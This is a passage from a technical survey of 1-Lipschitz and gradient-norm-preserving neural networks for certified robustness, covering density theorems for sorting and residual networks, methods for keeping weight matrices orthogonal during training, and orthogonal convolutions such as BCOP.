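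After training, batch normalization subtracts a fixed mean from each channel and multiplies the result by $\gamma/\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}$, where $\gamma$ is a learned number, $s^2$ the stored variance and $\epsilon$ a small constant. The layer is 1-Lipschitz only if no channel's factor exceeds 1 in absolute value, and GNP only if all the factors are 1 or −1. A channel with $\gamma=1$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 stretches distances about tenfold. During training, the output for one image also depends on the other images in the batch.

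Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, replaces each item in a sequence with an average of all items, weighted by a softmax over inner products. For example, if a sequence has three items with the values $0$, $t$ and $-t$, which also serve as queries and keys, the first item's inner products are all 0, so its output is the plain average, 0. Moving that item slightly away from 0 shifts weight towards $t$ or $-t$, and the derivative of its output with respect to its own value, at 0, is $(2t^2+1)/3$. This is 67 at $t=10$ and grows without limit as $t$ increases, so attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded.

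### When can sorting networks approximate every 1-Lipschitz function?

Preserving gradients removes the obstacle in Theorem 1, but it doesn't guarantee that GNP networks are dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions. Density means that for any 1-Lipschitz function and any error tolerance, some GNP network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on a bounded set.

The loss of expressive power comes from limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant separately, not from limiting the constant of the network as a whole. Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, proved density for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, including ReLU networks. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, although the product of its layer constants is 2. Eckstein calls this class of networks idealized, because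 enforcing the limit in practice requires penalties or restrictions on the weights.

Anil and colleagues used a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions, to prove density for sorting networks. The variant applies to a set of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded domain if the set meets two conditions. The set must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, which makes it a lattice. It must also separate points, meaning that for any two inputs and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some member takes those values at those inputs.

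The proof approximates a target $g$ to within $\varepsilon$ by taking minima and then maxima of functions in the set. For a fixed input $x$ and each other input $y$, some function in the set equals $g$ at both points. By continuity, this function is below $g+\varepsilon$ on a neighbourhood of $y$. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the domain, so the minimum of the corresponding functions is below $g+\varepsilon$ everywhere and still equals $g$ at $x$. Each $x$ gives such a minimum, which is above $g-\varepsilon$ on a neighbourhood of $x$. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods also cover the domain, so the maximum of the corresponding minima is within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ everywhere.

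A single linear layer can separate points. To obtain the maximum of two networks $f$ and $g$, Anil and colleagues run them side by side, apply MaxMin to the two outputs and keep the larger. The choice of norm matters because this construction stacks the networks' first weight matrices on top of each other. The theorem limits each row of the first matrix to length 1 and limits every later matrix in the ∞-norm, the largest sum of absolute entries in any row. Stacking adds rows without lengthening any, so the limits still hold.

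The theorem covers targets that are 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, as long as there is only one output, but the hidden layers may stretch Euclidean distances. If every layer has to satisfy the ℓ2 limit, the construction fails, because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can give a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. For example, the small network for $|x|$ in the previous section outputs $|x|/\sqrt2$ instead of $|x|$ when its last weights keep only the maximum.

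That failure comes from the construction, and another arrangement may still succeed. One does for $|x|$, because the last layer can combine the maximum with the minimum instead of discarding the minimum. Anil and colleagues did not know whether every 1-Lipschitz function has such an arrangement, but in experiments they had not yet found a function that their ℓ2 networks couldn't approximate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) still listed the question as an open problem in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*.

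### What sorting pairs cannot do

Zhang and colleagues proved strong limits for networks whose layers are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest entry. They call a network standard if it alternates linear layers with activations that act on each value separately. No standard 1-Lipschitz network, of any size, can approximate the $k$-th largest of $d\ge2$ inputs. With inputs between 0 and 1, its error somewhere is at least

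$$\frac12-\frac1{2d}.$$

The constant output 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2, so for large $d$ the best standard network is hardly more accurate than one that ignores its input. The result covers every 1-Lipschitz activation of this kind, including the absolute value. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradient attenuation can't fully explain weak networks in this norm.

The theorem does not apply to MaxMin because MaxMin compares values directly, but it compares only two at a time. A MaxMin network needs more than $\log_2 d$ layers to approximate the $k$-th largest of $d$ inputs in this norm, however wide it is. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it needs at least 11 layers. The earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite used at most four, for which their formula gives an error of at least 0.49. A MaxMin network's depth must grow in proportion to $d$ for it to represent every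 function from $d$ binary inputs to one binary output.

None of this applies to the ℓ2 norm, as Zhang and colleagues note. The matrix $M$ preserves all ℓ2 distances, so an ℓ2-limited network can compute the maximum of two numbers exactly by placing an absolute value between two copies of $M$. This construction is unavailable to a network limited in the ∞-norm because the absolute values of the entries in each row of $M$ sum to $\sqrt2$.

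Prach and Lampert found a limit that does hold in ℓ2, and it already appears with one input and one output. The function is a zigzag that rises, falls and rises again:

$$\mathcal N(x)=\begin{cases}x+1&\text{if }x\le-\tfrac12,\\-x&\text{if }-\tfrac12\le x\le\tfrac12,\\x-1&\text{if }x\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

They proved that no network of 1-Lipschitz layers can compute it exactly on the whole real line if the activations have two linear pieces, as ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value do. Networks with MaxMin or Householder activations can't compute it either, because these activations reduce to absolute values.

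Before the first fold, the hidden values move along a straight line as $x$ changes, with coordinate $t$ changing at some rate $\theta_t$. Taking the absolute value of that coordinate folds the line at some input $x_0$. Two inputs at distance $\delta/2$ on either side of $x_0$ have the same value in coordinate $t$, so the squared distance between their hidden vectors is at most $(1-\theta_t^2)\delta^2$. Later layers cannot increase this distance, so the average slope between the two inputs is at most $\sqrt{1-\theta_t^2}<1$, however far apart they are. But the zigzag's average slope approaches 1 over long distances, and is 0.99 between −100 and 100.

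The proof needs those long distances. Between −3 and 3, the zigzag's average slope from end to end is only 2/3, and the proof doesn't rule out a network that is correct on this interval. In experiments, Prach and Lampert trained three-layer networks of width 40 on 1,000 points from the interval. Networks with MaxMin or absolute values still had visible errors after 1,000 passes through the data, while those with an activation shaped like the zigzag fitted the function well. This is weaker evidence than a proof, since gradient descent may have missed suitable weights.

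This third activation, the N-activation, is GNP and acts on each value separately. It has slopes 1, −1 and 1, with two learned turning points. Prach and Lampert proved that a network of width 2 with N-activations can represent every continuous piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, using $k+5$ linear layers for a function with $k$ bends. One turning point may have to lie at minus infinity, which gives the absolute value. Their result narrows an earlier one by Neumayer and colleagues. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) summarizes that earlier result as showing that learned activations with three linear pieces are as expressive as any that act on each value separately.

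The extra functions made little difference to image classifiers. Replacing MaxMin with the N-activation changed certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by less than one percentage point in all nine settings that Prach and Lampert tried. They suggest that something other than expressiveness may be limiting these networks.

### Why ReLU works inside a residual layer

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that certain 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU are dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions with one output. At first sight this contradicts Theorem 1. Their layers, which a later section derives, subtract a correction from their input:

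$$\Phi(x)=x-\tau W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac2{\|W\|^2}.$$

Take two inputs, $\tau=2$, $b=0$ and a single row $W=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the ReLU outputs zero and nothing changes. If $x_1<x_2$, it outputs $(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt2$, and the layer returns

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-(x_2-x_1)\\x_2-x_1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x_2\\x_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

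This is MaxMin, and any other row of length 1 gives a Householder activation in the same way. The ReLU's slope, 0 or 1, only determines whether the layer applies a reflection. When the slope is 0, the gradient still passes through the path that carries $x$ around the ReLU.

Theorem 1 assumes that every signal passes through the activation between matrices of spectral norm at most 1. The same layer, written as an ordinary two-matrix network, breaks this assumption. Its first matrix, the identity stacked on $W$, has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, and its second, which recombines the results, has spectral norm $\sqrt5$. The layer is still 1-Lipschitz, although the product of these norms is $\sqrt{10}$. Both theorems can hold because they are about different networks.

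Murari and colleagues prove two density theorems, each of which relaxes the ℓ2 limit somewhere in the network. In one, the width and depth can grow without bound, and the network starts with a linear map of unrestricted norm. To compute $|x|$, this map can send $x$ to $(x,-x)$, which a MaxMin layer turns into $(|x|,-|x|)$, and the output keeps the first entry. The theorem covers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, which a designer can't tell by inspecting the weights. Implementations instead limit the norm of the first map to 1, and Murari and colleagues say that their theory doesn't show density for those networks.

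Their other theorem places explicit limits on every layer and needs a width of only $d+3$ for $d$ inputs. It uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear pieces. The network keeps a copy of the input in $d$ of its values and uses the other three to compute the pieces one at a time, storing the current minimum and the largest minimum so far. More pieces require more layers but no more width. The copy as a group and each of the other three values are 1-Lipschitz functions of the input, but the complete hidden vector need not be. The linear maps between the residual layers can therefore stretch Euclidean distances, much as in Anil and colleagues' ∞-norm construction. Neither theorem settles the question for MaxMin networks in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2.

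### Several outputs

All the density results above concern a single output, while a classifier has one score per class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the proof for sorting networks extends to several outputs because the coordinatewise maximum of two 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz. In ℓ2 this maximum may not be 1-Lipschitz, so the lattice argument fails at its first step. For example, $f(x)=(x,0)$ and $g(x)=(0,x)$ both have slope 1, but for positive $x$ their coordinatewise maximum is $(x,x)$, which has slope $\sqrt2$.

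Murari and colleagues showed that their residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves, and enforcing that constraint was left to future work. If each class had its own scalar network, the existing theorems would apply to each score. However, the difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores can change at a rate of up to 2, so the certified radius would be the margin divided by 2, about 29% smaller than the margin divided by $\sqrt2$ that a jointly 1-Lipschitz network allows. Two-class problems avoid this reduction because the sign of a single score can decide between the classes.

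## How is a weight matrix kept orthogonal during training?

An ordinary training step destroys orthogonality because gradient descent changes every entry of a matrix independently, while the entries of an orthogonal matrix depend on one another. For example, a 2×2 rotation matrix has four entries but only one free parameter, its angle. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for maintaining orthogonality into three families. The first adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards orthogonality, the second computes an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, and the third changes the optimizer so that it steps from one orthogonal matrix to another.

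### A penalty on the weights

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add to the training loss the penalty

$$R(W)=\frac\beta2\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of $W$ are orthonormal. For a wide matrix it can't reach zero, but it differs from the same expression with $WW^\top$ only by a constant, so its gradient pulls the singular values towards 1 for either shape.

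In practice, the network applies a correction after each ordinary step:

$$W\leftarrow W+\beta\,W(I-W^\top W).$$

The Parseval update changes each singular value from $\sigma$ to $\sigma+\beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$. The weights settle where this correction balances the push from the loss. Anil and colleagues give $\beta=0.0003$ as a common choice. Suppose the loss pushes a singular value up by 0.0001 at every step. It stops rising where $0.0003\,\sigma(\sigma^2-1)=0.0001$, at about 1.137. For twenty such layers, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 13, so a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would give a radius 13 times larger than that bound supports. Anil and colleagues found Parseval weights far from orthonormal in their MNIST experiments, although the correction still had a useful regularizing effect. A designer who wants a certificate has to bound each layer's actual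 spectral norm after training.

### Björck iteration and the polar factor

The second family of methods keeps the optimizer unchanged. Gradient descent trains an unrestricted matrix $V$, and each forward pass computes the weights $W=\Phi(V)$ with a map $\Phi$ whose output is orthogonal. Since $W$ doesn't depend on the input, it only has to be computed once per batch during training, and the finished network can store $W$ and discard $V$.

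These maps still require a lot of computation during training. Most multiply or invert $d\times d$ matrices, which takes a number of operations proportional to $d^3$, while applying $W$ to a batch of $b$ inputs takes $bd^2$. With $d=2048$ and $b=256$, multiplying two such matrices takes eight times as many operations as applying the layer.

Björck iteration, a 1971 algorithm that Anil and colleagues adopted for Lipschitz networks, starts from $A_0=V$ and repeats

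$$A_{k+1}=A_k\Big(I+\tfrac12(I-A_k^\top A_k)\Big)=\tfrac32A_k-\tfrac12A_kA_k^\top A_k.$$

This is the Parseval correction with $\beta=\tfrac12$, but it now runs inside the forward pass, and backpropagation goes through it.

To see why it works, write the singular value decomposition as $A_k=P\Sigma Q^\top$. Since $A_kA_k^\top A_k=P\Sigma^3Q^\top$, the step leaves $P$ and $Q$ alone and sends each singular value $\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma-0.5\sigma^3$. The new distance from 1 is

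$$1-(1.5\sigma-0.5\sigma^3)=\tfrac12(1-\sigma)^2(2+\sigma).$$

The gap between 1 and the new singular value is never negative, so singular values between 0 and 1 rise without overshooting. The new gap is also at most 1.5 times the square of the old one, so the last steps converge very fast. The limit is $PQ^\top$, which is orthogonal because $P$ and $Q$ are, and is the closest orthogonal matrix to $V$.

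Take $V=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, whose singular values are 1.618 and 0.618. Dividing by the larger one leaves 1 and 0.382. The value 1 stays where it is, and the other goes through 0.545, 0.737, 0.905 and 0.987. The matrices themselves start as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.618&0.618\\0&0.618\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.691&0.573\\-0.118&0.691\end{pmatrix}\to\cdots\to\frac1{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

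The limit is a rotation by about 27°.

The initial division ensures convergence. Anil and colleagues cite a sufficient condition, $\|V^\top V-I\|<1$, and meet it by scaling $V$ so that no singular value exceeds 1. Positive scaling doesn't change the limit. (Their formula for this property has a stray factor $\alpha$ on one side.) An easily computed upper bound on the spectral norm, such as the largest absolute row sum times the square root of the number of rows, is enough. But a loose bound makes the singular values small, and each step multiplies small values by only about 1.5. A singular value of 0.01 reaches only 0.034 after three steps and takes 14 steps to pass 0.999.

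Anil and colleagues ran two or three steps during training and 15 or more at the end, and found that this didn't hurt classification. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2023) give similar numbers, 3 and 15, in the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. If the initial scaling was valid, stopping early leaves some singular values below 1 and none above it, so the layer loses some gradient norm but stays 1-Lipschitz.

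The matrix $PQ^\top$ is known as the polar factor of $V$, and it also has a closed form:

$$W=(VV^\top)^{-1/2}V,\qquad WW^\top=(VV^\top)^{-1/2}\,VV^\top\,(VV^\top)^{-1/2}=I.$$

For a tall $V$, the product $VV^\top$ has no inverse, and the equivalent formula is $V(V^\top V)^{-1/2}$. Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, compute the inverse square root with Newton's iteration, which starts from $Y_0=VV^\top$ and $Z_0=I$ and repeats

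$$Y_{k+1}=\tfrac12Y_k(3I-Z_kY_k),\qquad Z_{k+1}=\tfrac12(3I-Z_kY_k)Z_k.$$

$Z_k$ converges to $(VV^\top)^{-1/2}$. In exact arithmetic, Newton's iteration is equivalent to Björck iteration. If $Z_kV$ has a singular value $\sigma_k$, then $Z_kY_k$ has the eigenvalue $\sigma_k^2$ in that direction, and the next step replaces $\sigma_k$ with $\tfrac12(3-\sigma_k^2)\sigma_k$, the same map as before. Newton's iteration needs three matrix products per step, while Björck's needs two.

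The polar factor can produce every orthogonal matrix, because an orthogonal $V$ is its own polar factor, but it changes abruptly where $V$ is nearly singular. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01 has the identity as its polar factor, and changing 0.01 to −0.01 turns that polar factor into a reflection. Xu and colleagues report that their layers are highly non-smooth in $V$ and that deep networks have trouble converging. They start the square layers from $V=I$ and add residual connections to make training easier.

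### The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential

Two other maps use skew-symmetric matrices, which satisfy $A^\top=-A$. Any square $V$ gives one, $A=V-V^\top$. The Cayley transform is

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists. Since $x^\top Ax=0$ for every $x$, we have $x^\top(I+A)x=\|x\|^2$, so $I+A$ sends no nonzero vector to zero. Transposing $W$ swaps the signs of $A$, and $I+A$ commutes with $I-A$, so

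$$W^\top W=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}=I.$$

The matrix exponential is $\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\cdots$. When $A$ is skew-symmetric, $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal because its transpose, $\exp(A)^\top=\exp(-A)$, is also its inverse. Computing the exponential takes a series of matrix products, with more needed when $A$ is large, whereas the Cayley transform takes one matrix inversion.

In two dimensions, $A$ has a single free entry $a$. The exponential rotates by $a$ radians, while the Cayley transform rotates by $2\arctan a$ in the opposite direction. The exponential therefore reaches a half-turn at $a=\pi$, but the Cayley transform cannot reach one for any finite $a$ and needs $a\approx115$ to turn by 179°.

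The Cayley transform cannot produce the half-turn because its output never has the eigenvalue −1. If $Wx=-x$, put $y=(I+A)^{-1}x$. Then $(I-A)y=-(I+A)y$, so $y=0$ and therefore $x=0$. This also excludes every orthogonal matrix with determinant −1, such as a reflection. The non-real eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix come in pairs with product 1, so a determinant of −1 requires at least one real eigenvalue to be −1. The exponential cannot produce these matrices either, since its determinant is $e^{\operatorname{tr}A}=e^0=1$, but it can produce every orthogonal matrix with determinant 1.

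Trockman and Kolter note that multiplying the Cayley transform by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s can produce the orthogonal matrices that the transform alone can't. Gradient descent can't learn these signs because they are discrete, and choosing them at random brought no improvement in their experiments. The restriction to determinant 1 doesn't limit a square layer followed by MaxMin, because swapping two rows of $W$ that feed the same pair, along with their biases, reverses the sign of the determinant without changing the sorted output.

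Both maps need a square matrix. For a rectangular layer, the designer builds a larger square matrix and keeps only some of its rows or columns. Trockman and Kolter pad $V$ with zeros so that they only need to invert a square matrix whose size is the smaller of the layer's two dimensions.

### Cholesky orthogonalization and block reflectors

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, use the Cholesky decomposition, which writes $VV^\top$ as $LL^\top$ with a lower triangular $L$. The weights are

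$$W=L^{-1}V,\qquad WW^\top=L^{-1}LL^\top L^{-\top}=I.$$

Solving a triangular system is cheap, and Hu and colleagues report that the method is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform. The result is the same as that of the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes the rows in order and removes from each its components along the earlier ones. For the matrix used in the Björck example it gives

$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

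a rotation by 45° instead of 27°. The first row keeps its direction and the second absorbs the whole change. The polar factor spreads the change over both rows and stays closer to $V$, at a Frobenius distance of 0.73 compared with 0.87. Hu and colleagues also propose a residual version, which orthogonalizes $I+V$ so that a small $V$ gives a layer close to the identity. They introduced it to make stacks of such layers easier to train.

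The block reflector avoids $d\times d$ inversions by using a smaller parameter matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, take a $d\times n$ matrix $V$ with $n<d$ independent columns and set

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top=I-2\Pi.$$

Here $\Pi$ projects vectors onto the column space of $V$, so $\Pi^\top=\Pi$ and $\Pi^2=\Pi$. Therefore $WW^\top=(I-2\Pi)^2=I-4\Pi+4\Pi=I$. The layer reverses every vector in the column space and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. When $n=1$, $W$ is the reflection used in Householder activations. When $n=d$, $W$ is $-I$ whatever $V$ contains, so Lai and colleagues keep $V$ non-square.

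Block reflectors form a much smaller set than the orthogonal matrices. $W$ is always symmetric, with exactly $n$ eigenvalues equal to −1, so it can't represent a quarter-turn in the plane. Such matrices have $n(d-n)$ degrees of freedom, at most $d^2/4$, compared with $d(d-1)/2$ for all orthogonal matrices. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer is not universal, but find deep networks of block reflectors competitive with those built from the exponential and the polar factor.

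| Map | Main cost for a $d\times d$ matrix | Rectangular matrices | Square orthogonal matrices it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björck iteration | Two matrix products per step | Directly | None |
| Polar factor by Newton's iteration | Three matrix products per step | Directly | None |
| Cayley transform | One $d\times d$ inverse | By padding and cropping | Any with eigenvalue −1, including all with determinant −1 |
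| Exponential | A series of matrix products | By padding and cropping | All with determinant −1 |
| Cholesky | One product, one factorization, one triangular solve | Directly, on the rows of a wide matrix or the columns of a tall one | None |
| Block reflector | One $n\times n$ inverse | By cropping | All non-symmetric ones, and symmetric ones without exactly $n$ eigenvalues of −1 |

Hu and colleagues see no theoretical reason to prefer one method of Lipschitz control over another in general, and they chose theirs by experiment. Most of these maps also work on convolutions after a Fourier transform.

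### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

The third family stores an orthogonal matrix $X$ and never lets it leave the set. Let $G$ be the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to $X$. Any small change to $X$ has the form $\epsilon XS$ for some matrix $S$, and

$$(X+\epsilon XS)^\top(X+\epsilon XS)=I+\epsilon(S+S^\top)+\epsilon^2S^\top S.$$

The term in $\epsilon$ vanishes only if $S$ is skew-symmetric. The optimizer therefore splits $X^\top G$ into a symmetric part, $\operatorname{sym}(X^\top G)$, which would stretch $X$, and a skew-symmetric part, $\operatorname{skew}(X^\top G)$, which rotates it. Removing the first part gives the projected gradient:

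$$G-X\operatorname{sym}(X^\top G)=X\operatorname{skew}(X^\top G).$$

A straight step in this direction still leaves a stretch of order $\epsilon^2$. To avoid this, the optimizer multiplies by an exponential,

$$X\leftarrow X\exp\!\big(-\eta\,\operatorname{skew}(X^\top G)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The new $X$ is a product of two orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that the Cayley transform or the polar factor can replace the exponential here.

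*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made this efficient enough for networks with billions of parameters. Its optimizer is a version of Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. This version computes both averages from the projected gradient and turns them into a skew-symmetric update $\Delta$, which already includes the learning rate. The printed algorithm mistakenly omits the skew-symmetric step, without which $\exp(\Delta)$ would not be orthogonal. It also mistakenly divides by the average square instead of its square root, which the version in the appendix uses.

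The main saving comes from cutting off the exponential series according to the size of the update:

$$\exp(\Delta)\approx\begin{cases}I+\Delta+\frac12\Delta^2&\text{if }\|\Delta\|_F<0.05,\\[2pt]I+\Delta+\frac12\Delta^2+\frac16\Delta^3&\text{if }0.05\le\|\Delta\|_F<0.25,\\[2pt]I+\Delta+\frac12\Delta^2+\frac16\Delta^3+\frac1{24}\Delta^4&\text{if }0.25\le\|\Delta\|_F<1.\end{cases}$$

For larger updates it computes the full exponential. According to Hu and colleagues, an update that uses the approximation adds at most five matrix multiplications.

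The quadratic approximation to $\exp(\Delta)$ is accurate at small learning rates because $\Delta$ describes only the change made in one step. Since $\Delta$ is skew-symmetric, $\exp(\Delta)$ rotates vectors within a set of planes, and in a plane with rotation angle $a$ the approximation stretches them by a factor of $\sqrt{1+a^4/4}$. When $\|\Delta\|_F<0.05$, every angle is below 0.036, and the stretch is less than two parts in ten million. The parameterization $W=\exp(V-V^\top)$ doesn't benefit from small learning rates, because its exponent describes the whole rotation from the identity. A quarter-turn has an angle of 1.57 at any learning rate, and needs about a dozen terms of the exponential series for similar accuracy.

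The saving is less reliable for wide layers. Adam typically changes each entry by at most about the learning rate $\eta$, so $\|\Delta\|_F$ can approach $\eta d$. With $\eta=0.001$ and $d=2048$, that is about 2, which would require the full exponential. In practice, the update is smaller because noisy gradients partly cancel in Adam's average. Hu and colleagues also observe that larger models need lower learning rates.

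The optimizer also averages its updates, following a method called Lookahead. Every $K$ steps, ordinary Lookahead moves the weights to the midpoint between their current values and those of $K$ steps earlier. The midpoint of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For the identity and a quarter-turn, it shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt's optimizer instead adds up the updates in a matrix $B=\sum\Delta$, returns to the earlier weights $X_{\text{slow}}$, and goes half as far:

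$$X_{\text{slow}}\leftarrow X_{\text{slow}}\exp(B/2),\qquad X\leftarrow X_{\text{slow}}.$$

In two dimensions, this gives exactly half the total angle. In higher dimensions, the order of rotations matters, so the result only approximates the halfway point. It is still orthogonal because $B$ is skew-symmetric.

Truncation errors can accumulate over many steps, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) the optimizer computes the singular value decomposition $X=P\Sigma Q^\top$ and replaces $X$ with its polar factor $PQ^\top$. The decomposition is computationally intensive, but with 50,000 images in batches of 256, it runs only once every 196 updates.

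Both safeguards improve accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, the full method had a CRA of 73.2% at radius 36/255, compared with 72.3% without the correction at the end of each epoch and 72.4% without the averaging. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 44.1%, 43.3% and 43.5%. The correction also helps keep the certificate valid, which these figures don't measure, because the certificate relies on the layers staying orthogonal.

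LipNeXt uses its optimizer only on square matrices. For a tall $X$ with orthonormal columns, multiplying on the right by an orthogonal matrix only rotates the columns within the space they span, so training could never change that space. To avoid this problem, the architecture keeps the number of channels constant throughout its main part, then uses pooling in place of rectangular layers.

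## How is a convolution made orthogonal?

A convolution slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image and outputs a weighted sum at every position. This is a linear map, so it has a weight matrix, and the gradient norm preserving (GNP) condition applies to that matrix. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels acting on a 32×32 image, the matrix is 65,536×65,536. If the kernel is 3×3, each of the matrix's 4.3 billion entries is either zero or a copy of one of the kernel's 36,864 weights. The maps from the previous section can't be applied directly to a matrix of this size, and their output would generally not be a convolution with a small kernel.

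### Why orthogonalizing the kernel is not enough

Reshaping the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and orthogonalizing that matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring windows overlap, so each pixel contributes to several outputs. Li and colleagues call this shortcut reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO).

The problem appears even with one channel and a one-dimensional signal that wraps around. With the kernel $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the convolution outputs $y_i=(x_i+x_{i-1})/\sqrt2$. The reshaped kernel is a single row of norm 1, so it is row-orthonormal. But the convolution is neither 1-Lipschitz nor norm-preserving, because it multiplies the constant signal $(1,1,1,1)$ by $\sqrt2$ and maps the alternating signal $(1,-1,1,-1)$ to zero.

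When a $k\times k$ kernel moves one pixel at a time, every pixel appears in $k^2$ windows. Collecting all the windows into one vector therefore multiplies the input's Euclidean norm by $k$ before the reshaped kernel is applied. Dividing the kernel by $k$ makes the layer 1-Lipschitz again, but the layer still maps the alternating signal in the example to zero.

Row-orthonormality requires more of the kernel. The rows of the large matrix are the layer's filters placed at every position, so each filter must be perpendicular to all the other filters and to every shifted copy that overlaps it. If $K_{m,c,j}$ is the weight from input channel $c$ to output channel $m$ at position $j$, then

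$$\sum_{c,j}K_{m,c,j}\,K_{l,c,j+t}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }m=l\text{ and }t=0,\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

for all output channels $m$ and $l$ and all shifts $t$. RKO guarantees this only for $t=0$.

Some researchers use the squared violations of these equations as a training penalty, which takes the same amount of computation for any image size. Achour and colleagues proved that a small penalty keeps the layer close to orthogonal however large the image is. In their example, a 3×3 layer with 128 channels and a penalty of $10^{-6}$ stretches no vector by more than 1.7%. But over twenty such layers, that bound grows to a factor of 1.4. As with Parseval networks, a certificate therefore can't assume a Lipschitz constant of 1.

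### One small matrix per frequency

Most exact constructions assume circular padding, in which a window that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. The convolution then acts the same way at every position, which makes the Fourier transform useful.

The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of waves. Shifting a wave by one pixel only multiplies it by a complex number of modulus 1, so a circular convolution can change a wave's amplitude and phase but not its frequency. With several channels, the convolution mixes the amplitudes that the channels have at the same frequency. Let $K_j$ be the matrix of weights at kernel position $j$, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. At frequency $\omega$, the convolution multiplies the vector of amplitudes by

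$$\hat K(\omega)=\sum_j K_j\,e^{-i\omega j}.$$

An image of $n\times n$ pixels has $n^2$ such matrices, which act independently. A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths, so the singular values of the whole convolution are those of all the matrices $\hat K(\omega)$ taken together. The convolution is row-orthonormal exactly when $\hat K(\omega)\hat K(\omega)^*=I$ at every frequency, where $*$ denotes the conjugate transpose. It is column-orthonormal exactly when $\hat K(\omega)^*\hat K(\omega)=I$ at every frequency.

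On a circle of length 4, the kernel $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has a 1×1 matrix at each of the four frequencies. Its modulus is $\sqrt2$ for the constant signal, 0 for the alternating signal, and 1 at the other two frequencies.

### BCOP: composing small kernels

Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), which Li and colleagues introduced, builds a kernel that meets the criterion without computing any Fourier transform. Its basic component is a kernel only two pixels wide. Let $P$ be a projector, a symmetric matrix with $P^2=P$, and place $P$ at the first position and $I-P$ at the second. With $z=e^{-i\omega}$, the matrix at frequency $\omega$ is $P+z(I-P)$. Since $P(I-P)=0$ and $|z|=1$,

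$$\big(P+z(I-P)\big)\big(P+\bar z(I-P)\big)=P+|z|^2(I-P)=I.$$

This kernel leaves some combinations of the channels in place and shifts the rest by one pixel. For example, with two channels $a$ and $b$ and a projector onto the direction $(1,1)$, it leaves the sum $a+b$ in place and shifts the difference $a-b$.

Composing two convolutions gives another convolution, whose kernel can be computed in advance. Kernels of widths $p$ and $q$ combine into one of width $p+q-1$. BCOP builds a $k\times k$ kernel by composing $k-1$ horizontal two-pixel kernels, $k-1$ vertical ones and one 1×1 convolution with an orthogonal matrix, so a 3×3 kernel takes five components. Björck iteration produces the orthogonal matrix, as well as matrices $U$ with orthonormal columns, which give the projectors $P=UU^\top$ used in the two-pixel kernels.

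Gradient descent cannot change the rank of a projector, which causes a difficulty in training. The rank equals the trace, which varies continuously with the weights but must be a whole number, so it stays constant. For example, $P=I$ leaves every channel in place and $P=0$ moves every channel by one pixel, and no continuous path of two-pixel kernels of this form connects the two. Li and colleagues fix every rank at half the number of channels. They proved that this loses no expressive power if the layer has twice as many channels. A projector of rank $r$ on $n$ channels can be paired with one of rank $n-r$ on $n$ extra channels, which gives a total rank of $n$ out of $2n$ and leaves the original channels unaffected.

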